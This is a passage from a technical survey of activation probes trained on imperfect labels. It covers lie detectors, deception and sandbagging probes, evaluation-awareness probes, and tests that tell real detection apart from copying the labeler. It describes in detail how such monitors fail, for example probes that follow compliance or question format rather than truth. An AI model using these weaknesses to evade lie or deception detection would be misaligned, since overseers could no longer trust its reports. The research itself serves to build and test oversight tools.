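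Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they trained one probe both to fit the labels on the easy data and to give a claim and its negation opposite scores on the unlabeled hard data. In the second, they added up the scores of 128 or 256 directions, hoping that at least some would track the truth. They weighted each direction either by how well it did on the easy data or by whether it agreed with the others.

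Both remedies helped on some tests, but neither worked reliably across them. On LIAR, only ensembles built from the directions of greatest variation followed correctness more than political leaning. Weighting by agreement also has the same weakness as label models, because it strengthens whatever feature most of the directions share.

Another experiment mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores. The researchers measured what share of the variation in scores came from differences among the math solutions. This share is 50% when a method treats opinions and math alike, and close to 100% when it gives confident scores only to math. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, so a confident score did not show that the question had an answer.

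The easy-to-hard probe had one clear success. On Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on number comparisons separated malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.67 on the 8B model.

### A preference for poems about the sun

Without labels, a method finds whatever is most salient. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) designed a task that such a method was certain to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun", and that poem always counted as the better one. The instructions asked only which poem was better.

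The method has a language model label its own training data. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no labels contradict each other, as they would if two different answers to one question were both marked true. On the poems, the method did no better than guessing.

Llama 70B can certainly detect whether a poem contains the word "sun", but it had no information linking that word to quality. A probe trained on a few labeled pairs would presumably find the rule at once, because the labels would provide that link. OpenAI's experiment with five weakly labeled examples suggested that even poor labels can provide this kind of information.

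The method works well where the property is salient. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a Llama model reached 90.9% when fine-tuned on its own labels, compared with 92.0% on true labels and 81.9% on labels from GPT-4o. A linear probe trained without labels, using the same consistency idea as Canavan and colleagues' first remedy, reached 63.0%.

Wen and colleagues also compared the model's own labels with true labels, after randomly flipping enough true labels to make both sets equally accurate. The model's own labels worked better as examples in the prompt. This seems to be the opposite of OpenAI's finding that random errors do less harm than patterned ones, but a prompt holds at most a few hundred examples, too few for random errors to average out. The model would also tend to make the errors in its own labels anyway, so repeating them does little further harm. A probe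 could probably copy such errors easily, because the activations already represent the beliefs behind them.

### Lie detectors that follow compliance

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight probes from earlier work, plus a version of one adapted to chat, on 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered questions once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the sun circles the Earth. The study counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes.

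In the basic test, every true reply follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a character's prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognizing the prompt. The study therefore includes a second version that places true and false replies alike after the character's prompt.

Three smaller tests each set truth against one possible shortcut:

- For likelihood, a series of earlier questions rewards false answers, so the model comes to expect another false one.
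- For persona belief, the prompt describes a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, without telling the model to say so.
- For compliance, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a false one as "[11]".

The table shows AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B. In the last three columns, a score near 0 means the probe ranks answers by the shortcut or by something correlated with it.

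| Training examples and labels | Characters, own prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements labeled true or false | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts, labeled by an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
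| Role-play replies, labeled honest or deceptive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after an instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with conflicting examples | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the older probes score well in the first column, but two of them fall below chance in the second, and every older probe in the table falls below chance on compliance. More training data didn't prevent this, since the probe in the sixth row had the largest training set (129,776 replies) and the lowest compliance score.

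The third row is the closest to training on heuristic labels. Every statement in that training set is true, so the probe had no falsehoods to learn from. The two classes differ only in the instruction before each statement, so half the labels are wrong as labels for lying.

The first two rows are harder to explain, because their labels were correct. In the chat version, the user asks the model to state a fact, so an affirmative or negated statement obeys the request exactly when it is true. This overlap might explain the low score on compliance, but the version without any request scored even lower. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* suggests that models represent dishonesty and disobedience similarly because they are trained to be honest. Alternatively, the probes may respond to wrong answers in a broad sense, which includes answers in the wrong brackets.

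The new probe uses the same kinds of statement but adds questions with an instruction to answer falsely. For example, one prompt instructs the model to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The label still marks "Yes" as honest. The models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the false answer in these examples, so the true answer was neither the instructed one nor the likely one.

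The conflicting examples make up a third of the training data, so compliance (s in the earlier notation) agrees with truth on only two-thirds of the examples. This lowers g_s from 2 to 0.67, while g_y stays at 2. A difference-in-means probe would then follow compliance only if its squared length were more than three times that of truth. The new probe uses logistic regression, which is less likely to follow compliance because doing so would misclassify a third of the training examples.

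Perfect scores on the three small tests are unsurprising, as the study notes, because the training data target those shortcuts. The results on characters are better evidence. The new probe averaged at least 0.900 across all three models and both versions of that test. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.892 on a wizard from Harry Potter when both replies followed the same prompt.

A probe that passes the three tests can still be unreliable. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 on the characters when both replies followed the same prompt. Some other feature, which nobody has identified, must have caused the low score.

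### Directions that transfer

When a probe fails on new data, its training labels may still have contained enough information for it to succeed. Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play replies from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). GPT-4o labeled each reply as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones.

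They first reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the training data vary most. They then used labels from the new dataset to search for the few directions that worked best on it, keeping 8 to 15 on average. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play labels.

| Probe trained on role-play | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
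| Directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Directions chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

The directions that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. The useful directions were present, and the labels were good enough to set their weights, but the probe also relied on other directions that worked only for role-play.

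The method in the middle row of the table uses no data from the new task. For each direction, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest, described the difference and rated how well it would generalize. The researchers kept the 19 directions that received the top rating twice. Keeping only these directions closed 78% of the gap on insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging.

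The method is promising for heuristic labels because a reader can reject a direction that plainly represents length or tone. It helps less when the rating model and the labeler share a bias. GPT-4o's labels were also the ground truth for the new datasets, so a direction that transfers could partly represent what GPT-4o tends to label as deceptive.

### How many kinds of example the labels cover

Choosing directions works only if the training examples are varied enough to reveal the right ones. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured the effect of this variety for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply would harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Each conversation was labeled with the class the model had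 been told to write, so a conversation that doesn't fit that class has the wrong label.

Each property covers several kinds of conversation. For example, a reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing for no reason, contradicting the supplied document or repeating an outdated answer. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others, first with conversations written by the models and then with real ones.

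| Property | Examples needed for half the possible gain | Transfer AUROC, synthetic | Transfer AUROC, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 22 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | 22 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Follows the instruction | 164 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

When training and test examples were of the same kind, all three properties were about equally easy to learn, needing a median of 7 to 11 synthetic examples for half the gain. The properties differed in how well probes transferred from one kind to another. A probe trained only on unjustified refusals can separate the classes by detecting refusals, which doesn't help it recognize a reply that misreads a document. Each kind has its own shortcut, and only training on a mixture of kinds rules them all out.

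Checkervarty offers a rough formula for the cost. With K kinds and a transfer AUROC of T, a mixed training set must be about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as large as one for a single kind. For instruction-following, with six kinds and a T of 0.59 on real conversations, R is 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. For high-stakes situations, with four kinds and a T of 0.87, R is 1.8, against a measured 1.5. The formula was within a factor of two on 12 of the 14 real test sets.

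Adding more labeled examples doesn't make up for missing kinds of instruction-following. When the prompt defined instruction-following without listing its kinds, a probe trained on 80 examples written by Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.78, but one trained on 590 reached only 0.71. When the prompt listed the kinds, the probe reached 0.88. The drop with more examples resembles what Tyagi and Heimersheim saw with synthetic spam, and the probe may likewise have been learning Llama's writing style.

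Some of the difference between properties may come from the test labels. The high-stakes test sets come from McKenzie and colleagues, use GPT-4o's ratings as ground truth, and leave out borderline cases, which probably makes transfer easier. For the other two properties, Checkervarty required two language-model judges to agree with the intended label and checked 30% to 40% of the examples by hand.

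### Minimal pairs and larger models

Researchers can remove the correlates from each example instead of covering every kind of example. Wu and Wei found that probes reach high scores on many public safety datasets with only 32 labels, because the words alone predict the label. They built six new datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the text that decides the label. For example, a true statement about which military branch someone served in becomes false when the branch is changed. Length, topic and style barely differ within a pair, so they can't predict the label.

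The truth labels come from a database of facts. For harmful requests, Claude rewrote each request and wrote a harmless twin, and the label records which of the two is harmful. Claude might still word harmful and harmless requests differently, so the researchers tracked words that kept appearing on one side and had later pairs use them on the other. The labels for content policy violations combine human votes, lists of categories and language models' judgments.

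Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC on 20 models. With a million labels, the error on truth fell from 0.18 for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. For a probe that reads all layers, they fitted

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model removes about 14% of the error. With D labels instead of a million, the expected error is

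E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.14 with 10,000. With more labels it levels off just below 0.10, and only a larger model lowers it further. Laws of the same form held for all six tasks, with different constants.

These laws predict agreement with the test labels, which come from the same recipe as the training labels. On the truth dataset, where nearly all the labels should be correct, a falling error means that larger models make the truth easier to read. With a fallible labeler the meaning is less clear. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the labeler gets a share ε of each wrong. A probe that ranks every example perfectly by the truth puts a random pair in the labeled order with probability

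(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε

The first term covers pairs in which both labels are right, and the second covers pairs in which one is wrong. Both examples in a pair of the second kind belong to the same class, so their order is random. The perfect probe's measured error is therefore ε, regardless of model size. A probe can get a lower error only by predicting some of the labeler's mistakes.

The policy task fitted the size law least well, and Wu and Wei suspect that noisier labels are the reason. However, a limit from label noise would show up first on the largest models, and the largest deviation was on the smallest one. Error on this task kept falling as models grew, which may be because larger models better represent either policy violations or the labelers' habits.

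## Tests that tell recovery from copying

A probe should have low error on held-out heuristic labels whether it has recovered the property or copied the labeler, so only a test where the two would give different results can tell them apart. Of the six tests in the table, the random-label control can't do this, although some studies interpret it as if it could.

| Test | Recovery predicts | Copying predicts | Status |
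|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler-error set | The probe repeats few of the labeler's mistakes | The probe repeats most of them | Run, mainly in weak-to-strong experiments |
| Crossed design | The score follows the property | The score follows the labeler's shortcut | Run on probes with correct training labels |
| Two labelers | Both probes answer alike where the labelers disagree | Each probe sides with its own labeler | Proposal |
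| Surface baseline | The probe beats length and text-only classifiers on trusted labels | The probe may do no better than they do | Run, often on labels that aren't trusted |
| Learning curve | Accuracy on the labeler's mistakes rises as labels are added | That accuracy falls | Run for fine-tuned models, a proposal for probes |
| Random-label control | The probe does far better on real labels than on random ones | The same | Run |

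### Accuracy on the labeler's mistakes

The most direct test measures c, the share of the labeler's mistakes that the probe repeats, on a random sample of held-out examples with trusted labels. Even a probe that recovers the property will repeat a few mistakes by chance. If its errors were unrelated to the labeler's, c would equal 1 − r, the rate at which the probe is wrong where the labeler is right. Hard examples raise c somewhat above that rate without copying, and measuring c for a probe trained on trusted labels shows by how much.

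With n labeler errors, the 95% margin of error on c is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n). The table shows how many random trusted labels it takes to find n errors.

| Labeler errors | Margin on c | Labeler wrong 5% of the time | Wrong 10% | Wrong 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 1,000 labels | 500 | 250 |
| 100 | 10 points | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 200 | 7 points | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 5 points | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

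A better labeler leaves fewer disagreements to test on, so the test needs more examples. The check of Claude's hallucination labels described at the start covered 50 entities and found eight disagreements, which would give a margin of error of 35 points. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) comes closer to having enough disagreements. GPT-4o mini labeled the training data for a probe that predicts whether Llama-3.1-8B will solve a math problem, and people labeled the test answers. They agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of answers in three problem sets. At those rates, 1,000 answers from each set would include 91, 52 and 66 disagreements, giving margins of 10, 14 and 12 points.

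Even a small error rate in the trusted labels can make a perfect probe appear to copy the labeler. Suppose the labeler is wrong 5% of the time and the trusted labels 1% of the time, independently. About 16% of the labeler's apparent errors are then mistakes in the trusted labels. A perfect probe agrees with the labeler on those examples, so it would appear to copy that share of the labeler's errors.

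An overall drop in accuracy can't replace a measurement of c. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe matched a judge's labels on 78.1% of held-out examples but matched human labels about 11 points less often. The paper attributes the gap to the judge's disagreement with people, which was about 26%. If the labels were yes-or-no and these figures described similar examples, the earlier formulas would put c at 71%. But there were three possible labels, so the probe could differ from the judge and still be wrong, and the same figures allow any c from 42% to 71%.

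Checking only the examples where the probe and the labeler disagree misses every mistake that the probe has copied, because the two agree on those examples. If the probe were a perfect copy, there would be nothing to check. This approach does seem to take less work, and for a yes-or-no property, exactly one of the two is wrong on each example checked.

Sampling both groups solves this, though it saves fewer labels than one might hope. Suppose there are 10,000 held-out examples and the labeler is wrong on 500. The probe disagrees with the labeler on 800 examples, including 320 of those 500, so it repeats the other 180 errors and c is 36%. With 700 trusted labels, the best split is about 600 agreements and 100 disagreements, which gives a margin of error for c of 14 percentage points. The margin is 16 points if all 700 are drawn at random and 17 if they are split evenly between the groups.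 Shared mistakes make up only 2% of the agreements, so finding them takes many labels under any of these plans.

If someone already knows the labeler's error rate, the disagreements are enough to estimate c. Here the error rate is 5% and the probe corrects the labeler on 3.2% of all examples, so c = 1 − 3.2/5, or 36%. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed error rate. A rate of 4% would give 20%, and 6% would give 47%.

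Another way to reduce the number of human labels needed is to have people check examples the labeler is likely to have gotten wrong. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this with an existing dataset by giving annotators a disproportionate number of the examples on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels. The resulting set is harder than the full dataset, and selecting examples by Claude's answers may distort Claude's score on it. To limit this, the first annotators worked without seeing any model's answers. Annotators who check a probe shouldn't see its output or the heuristic label either.

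Researchers can also create labeler errors. *BiasScope* (2026) took 620 test items for language-model judges and generated ten versions of each with an added bias that might lead a judge to the wrong verdict. People then verified that the bias had caused the misjudgments. This method supplies many errors, but only of the kinds it injects, so c may differ for the labeler's natural mistakes.

### Varying the property and the shortcut separately

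In a crossed design, the property and a suspected shortcut vary independently, so the test set contains all four combinations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies this design to probes that detect whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in format.

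Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in this way, after matching the lengths of the two kinds of prompt. A language model then rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as casually formatted evaluation prompts. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four combinations of prompt kind and format. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

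| Training data | Evaluation, benchmark format | Evaluation, casual format | Ordinary use, casual format | Ordinary use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two combinations | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Switching from ordinary use to evaluation raises the first probe's rate by 2 points, averaged over formats. Switching to benchmark format raises it by 97 points, averaged over ordinary use and evaluation. For the second probe, the increases are 96 and 3 points, respectively.

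However, the second probe may have learned to recognize chat topics instead of evaluation, since all the ordinary prompts, rewritten or not, came from messages in one collection of chats. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are stand-ins. The rewriting also produced some prompts that contained an answer, and the first probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations until Devbunova removed the answers.

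The four combinations can also come from a model's own output. For the study of correctness and self-judgment, Lu collected 249 to 2,146 answers per model and subject in which the two conflicted. Natural examples have no traces of rewriting, but they can differ in other ways, so Lu checked that the pattern remained after adjusting for answer length and probability.

A paired edit changes one property of a single example. For instance, one edit can make a correct answer longer by adding a few harmless sentences, and another can make it wrong by changing a date. For a linear probe, the score changes by w·(h′ − h), where h and h′ are the activations before and after the edit, so whatever the two versions share cancels out. If the probe has recovered correctness, its score should respond to the changed date and hardly at all to the extra sentences.

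Both methods test only shortcuts that someone has thought of. They also can't show where a shortcut came from unless the labeler also labels the same examples. If the labeler and the probe both flag padded correct answers, the probe has probably copied the labeler. If only the probe flags them, it learned the shortcut from some coincidence in the training data.

### Two labelers with different biases

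Researchers can detect copying without any trusted labels by using two labelers with different biases. They train one probe on each labeler's labels, using the same examples, layer and settings, and then compare the probes on the examples where the labelers disagree. If the probes copy, each will match its own labeler on those examples, whereas probes that recover the property will give the same answer as each other.

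If one labeler flags wrong or long answers in the earlier set of 1,000, and another flags answers that are wrong or contain jargon, they disagree on 160 correct answers: 80 long ones without jargon and 80 short ones with it. Two probes that copy their labelers would disagree on all 160, while two that recover correctness would accept them all. The test can't distinguish copying from recovery on the 20 correct answers that are long and contain jargon, because both labelers flag them.

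Language-model judges disagree often enough to make this test practical. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several on a safety dataset, and every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples. Labeling 1,000 to 2,000 examples with two judges would supply about 200 disagreements, enough to estimate how often the probes differ on them to within 7 percentage points. Probes trained on two halves of the same labeler's data also differ sometimes, so the natural baseline is how often they do.

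Agreement between the probes is weaker evidence than disagreement. If both labelers prefer a confident tone, both probes may learn this preference and agree. The probes will also agree if they both follow some other feature. The labelers should therefore have as little in common as possible.

One judge can serve as two labelers if its prompts differ, but prompts that change only how lenient it is may not make a useful pair. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples in a judge's prompt. When most of them were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers, which raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark of questions about videos. When most were rejections, its verdicts still tracked those of people. If a lenient and a normal version of this judge disagreed about an answer, the lenient one would almost always be the one that accepted it. Probes trained on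 their labels might therefore rank answers identically and differ only in their cutoffs. It would be better to prompt one version to favor detail and the other to favor brevity.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) used an older version of this idea with human annotators. It tested language models on examples from crowdworkers who had written none of the training data, and found evident annotator bias in two of three datasets. Srey and colleagues trained probes on labels from three automatic labelers and compared the probes' AUROCs, but did not compare the probes' answers on examples where the labelers disagreed.

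### Surface baselines

A surface baseline predicts the labels from features of the text, such as an answer's length or the words in it, without using activations. If the baseline is as accurate as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond such features.

Such baselines can be very strong. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For sentiment, activations did 13 points better than the classifier. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding activations to information from the prompt improved predictions of whether a model would answer correctly by at most about 3 points, which was within the noise. The gain was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse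 or make something up.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) introduces "validation power", the gap between a surface baseline's agreement with a set of labels and perfect agreement. When this gap is almost zero, even perfect agreement with the labels is uninformative. This can happen even when the labels are correct, for instance when each label records which prompt produced the text and the prompts led to different styles.

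#### A length rule that nearly matched the probe

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) gives an example where length could explain most of a probe's apparent success. The paper tested 50 language-model judges on a benchmark built so that the better-looking answer is usually the worse one.

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers | 0.456 |
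| Always prefer the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the judges' activations | 0.846 |
| The same probe after removing nine surface features | 0.686 |
| The same, with shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The probe looks excellent compared with the verdicts, but it beats the length rule by less than five points. Mukherjee and Sitaram used regression to separate the two signals, removing whatever length, position, formatting and certain word choices could predict. The probe then lost nearly half of its advantage over chance but still did far better than with shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, the probe scored 0.684 and the verdicts scored 0.482.

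The figure of 0.686 could understate how well the probe detects quality, because short answers are mostly the better ones on this benchmark, so removing length also removes some information about quality. It could also be too high, since the probe may still use surface features that weren't among the nine.

Across eight benchmarks, the probe improved most on the verdicts where length best predicted the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram use this correlation to decide when a judge's activations are worth reading. We would also expect this correlation if the probe had partly learned length from the labels.

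The experiment shows that the judges' activations contain a better signal than their verdicts. It doesn't test copying, because the probe was trained on human labels. A probe trained on the verdicts might well have learned the judges' preference for long answers instead.

#### A length rule that won

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a failing chain of reasoning becomes unrecoverable. To label that step, they restarted the model from many points along the chain and counted how often it still reached the right answer. The step usually comes late, so as a baseline they predicted that it falls a fixed fraction of the way through the chain.

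On Qwen3-4B, a probe trained to find the step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of 2,289 cases, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of the ten training runs. On the 8B model, a different probe scored 42.9% and the rule 50.3%.

But the 4B probe hadn't simply learned the length rule, since in about a third of cases only one of the two found the step. Averaging five probes scored 2.6 points above the rule, with an interval of 0.2 to 5.0, though a second version of the training gave no clear gain. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels hide some of what the probes detect, because each point had only 4 to 16 restarts.

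They also decided in advance that a probe must beat the best baseline by 0.05 AUROC to count as using the activations. A probe that predicted whether the final answer would be right scored 0.81 on both models. A baseline that combined decision trees over 11 features of the text scored 0.78 and 0.77, so the probe failed this test. It would have passed if the best baseline had been logistic regression on the same features, which scored 0.75 and 0.74.

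#### Making the comparison fair

The baseline should be trained on at least as many labels as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count classifier's AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000.

The comparison also needs trusted test labels to show whether the probe copied the labeler. McKenzie and colleagues found that their high-stakes probe clearly beat a classifier based on word statistics, so simple word statistics don't explain its performance. But GPT-4o also labeled the test set, so a probe that had learned subtler patterns in GPT-4o's labels would have beaten the classifier too.

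The comparison is more informative on examples with misleading surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests with such cues to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings.

Comparing a probe with a baseline can rule out only the features that the baseline uses. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with rules based on prompt length and special tokens. Neither rule would have shown that Devbunova's first probe followed the layout of the question.

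### Learning curves

A probe that copies a pattern in its labels should learn the pattern better with more labels. The test is to train probes on, say, 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 heuristic labels and measure r and c each time on the same trusted examples. Both start near chance. r rises in either case, but c falls if the probe recovers the property and rises if it copies the labeler. If the property is more salient than the labeler's habit, c may fall and then rise, as the probe learns the property and then the labeler's exceptions to it.

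Testing the probe on the same labeler errors at every training-set size makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that when the training set grows from 4,000 to 16,000 labels, a probe goes from right to wrong on 30 of 200 labeler errors and from wrong to right on 10. Its accuracy on them has fallen by 10 points, with a margin of error of 6 points. With a separate set of 200 errors at each size, the margin would be about 10 points, and the fall would be hard to distinguish from chance.

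A flat curve doesn't rule out copying. The difference-in-means direction barely changes once the group averages are stable, so the probe can copy a salient shortcut from the first few hundred labels and get no worse as more are added. The value of c then matters more than its slope. c can also change if the weight penalty has less effect as the data grow, so the penalty's strength relative to the average loss should stay fixed.

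The closest published results are for OpenAI's fine-tuned preference models, whose accuracy rose and then fell during training. Wu and Wei's curves for probes can't show whether c was rising, because their test labels come from the same source as the training labels.

### Random-label control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a different concern, that a powerful probe can memorize a task instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech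 task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorizing words. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

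A control task can't detect copying, because its labels are random, while the labeler's mistakes follow a pattern that a probe can learn. For the labeler that flags wrong or long answers, a control task might flag a random 60% of answers, so that no probe could beat 60% accuracy on new ones. A copying probe that scores 100% on the heuristic labels would then have a selectivity of 40 points, and a recovering probe that scores 90% would have a selectivity of 30. The copying probe has the higher selectivity, as it does the higher ordinary held-out accuracy.

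High selectivity shows that the activations encode something that predicts the labels, which may be the property, a shortcut or the labeler's habits. Some studies claim more than this supports. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that high selectivity means the activations genuinely encode the target property.

In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues trained probes to recognize genres, partly on human-reviewed GPT-4 labels. They compared these with probes trained on the same network with random weights, and reasoned that beating the random network would rule out spurious correlation. But a trained network also represents formatting, tone and other shortcuts better than a random one does, so the comparison can't rule them out.

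Control tasks are still useful for choosing a probe that memorizes less. Hewitt and Liang found that smaller neural networks, stronger weight penalties and fewer training examples could all help, but dropout helped unreliably. In part-of-speech tagging, cutting the training data reduced memorization more than it reduced accuracy on the real task. This is encouraging for probes trained on few labels, but they could still learn a labeler's habit such as flagging long answers, because a single rule takes far fewer examples to learn than thousands of random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a control task is a pure memorizer, so the task may not resemble the problem it is meant to control for.

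If the shortcut is known, the control can target it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by reading position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. On two models, the probes' AUROCs were on average 0.28 and 0.26 higher than this control's. The probes must use something besides position, though they may use position too.

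### When a null result means too little data

A test may find no copying only because it had too few examples. If a probe repeats none of 20 labeler errors, c could still be about 14%. To claim recovery, one has to show that c is below a level fixed in advance, as Subhnil and colleagues fixed their margin of 0.05.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, make the same point about probes that look for social bias. For a classifier with no information, tested on n₁ examples of one class and n₀ of the other, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

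√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12n₁n₀))

With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the AUC of a probe at chance has a standard error of 0.058, so 95% of results fall between about 0.39 and 0.61. A probe with an AUC of 0.55 on 100 examples could be useless or moderately good. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" and not as evidence that the model is unbiased.

Comparisons between two methods usually need even more data. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to predict when a misleading cue would change a model's answers to physics questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a baseline using the model's uncertainty, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The test had 135 groups of related questions and would have needed about 2,900 to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of that size.

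Power also falls when only some of the examples carry any evidence. In Hai and Li's model, a share α of the texts reveals the relevant attribute and the rest are neutral. Even if a probe separates the revealing texts perfectly, its AUROC can't exceed

1 − (1 − α)²/2

because it has to guess when both texts in a pair are neutral. With α at 0.3 the limit is 0.755, and at 0.05 it is 0.55.

### What decoding and intervention can't show

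If a probe can decode a property from a model's activations, those activations contain information correlated with the property. An intervention, which edits the activations while the model runs, shows whether the edited part affects the output, but neither result shows which concept the probe tracks.

Suppose a probe's direction is **a** + **b**, where **a** represents wrongness and **b** represents length. If adding this direction to a judge's activations changes its verdict, the judge could be using only wrongness, only length or both, so the change doesn't show which one the probe mainly reads.

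Mukherjee and Sitaram show that a probe can decode people's preferences from a judge's activations and that editing those activations changes the verdict. They treat it as a separate claim that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict, and they don't establish it. Removing a direction associated with length eliminated the judges' preference for long answers, but their agreement with human labels stayed the same. There was also almost no correlation (0.06) between how early in the network an edit could change a judge's verdict and how much the probe improved on that verdict.

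*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) more directly separates what a probe can decode from what the model uses. For toxicity, sentiment and two other concepts, it traced which internal features feed a probe and which feed the model's output. Switching off the features that fed only the probe never changed the output, while switching off those that fed only the output always changed it and had little effect on the probe's score.

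Testing whether the model uses the information is even less helpful for detecting copying. A probe can imitate a judge from another company using features that never influence the probed model's answers, so an intervention with no effect doesn't rule out copying. An intervention that changes the answers doesn't rule it out either, because the model may use the same shortcut as the judge. Only examples where the candidate concepts differ can show which one the probe tracks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes perfect aliasing, where the training data contain no such examples, so someone has to find or build them.

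## What a small set of trusted labels adds

Trusted labels are expensive, and measuring c, the share of the labeler's mistakes that a probe repeats, can use up several hundred of them. A researcher could instead use the same labels to train the probe, or to choose between probes with different layers, weight penalties or training times. A researcher with only 300 labels has to decide how to divide them among these uses.

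### Why the same labels can't do everything

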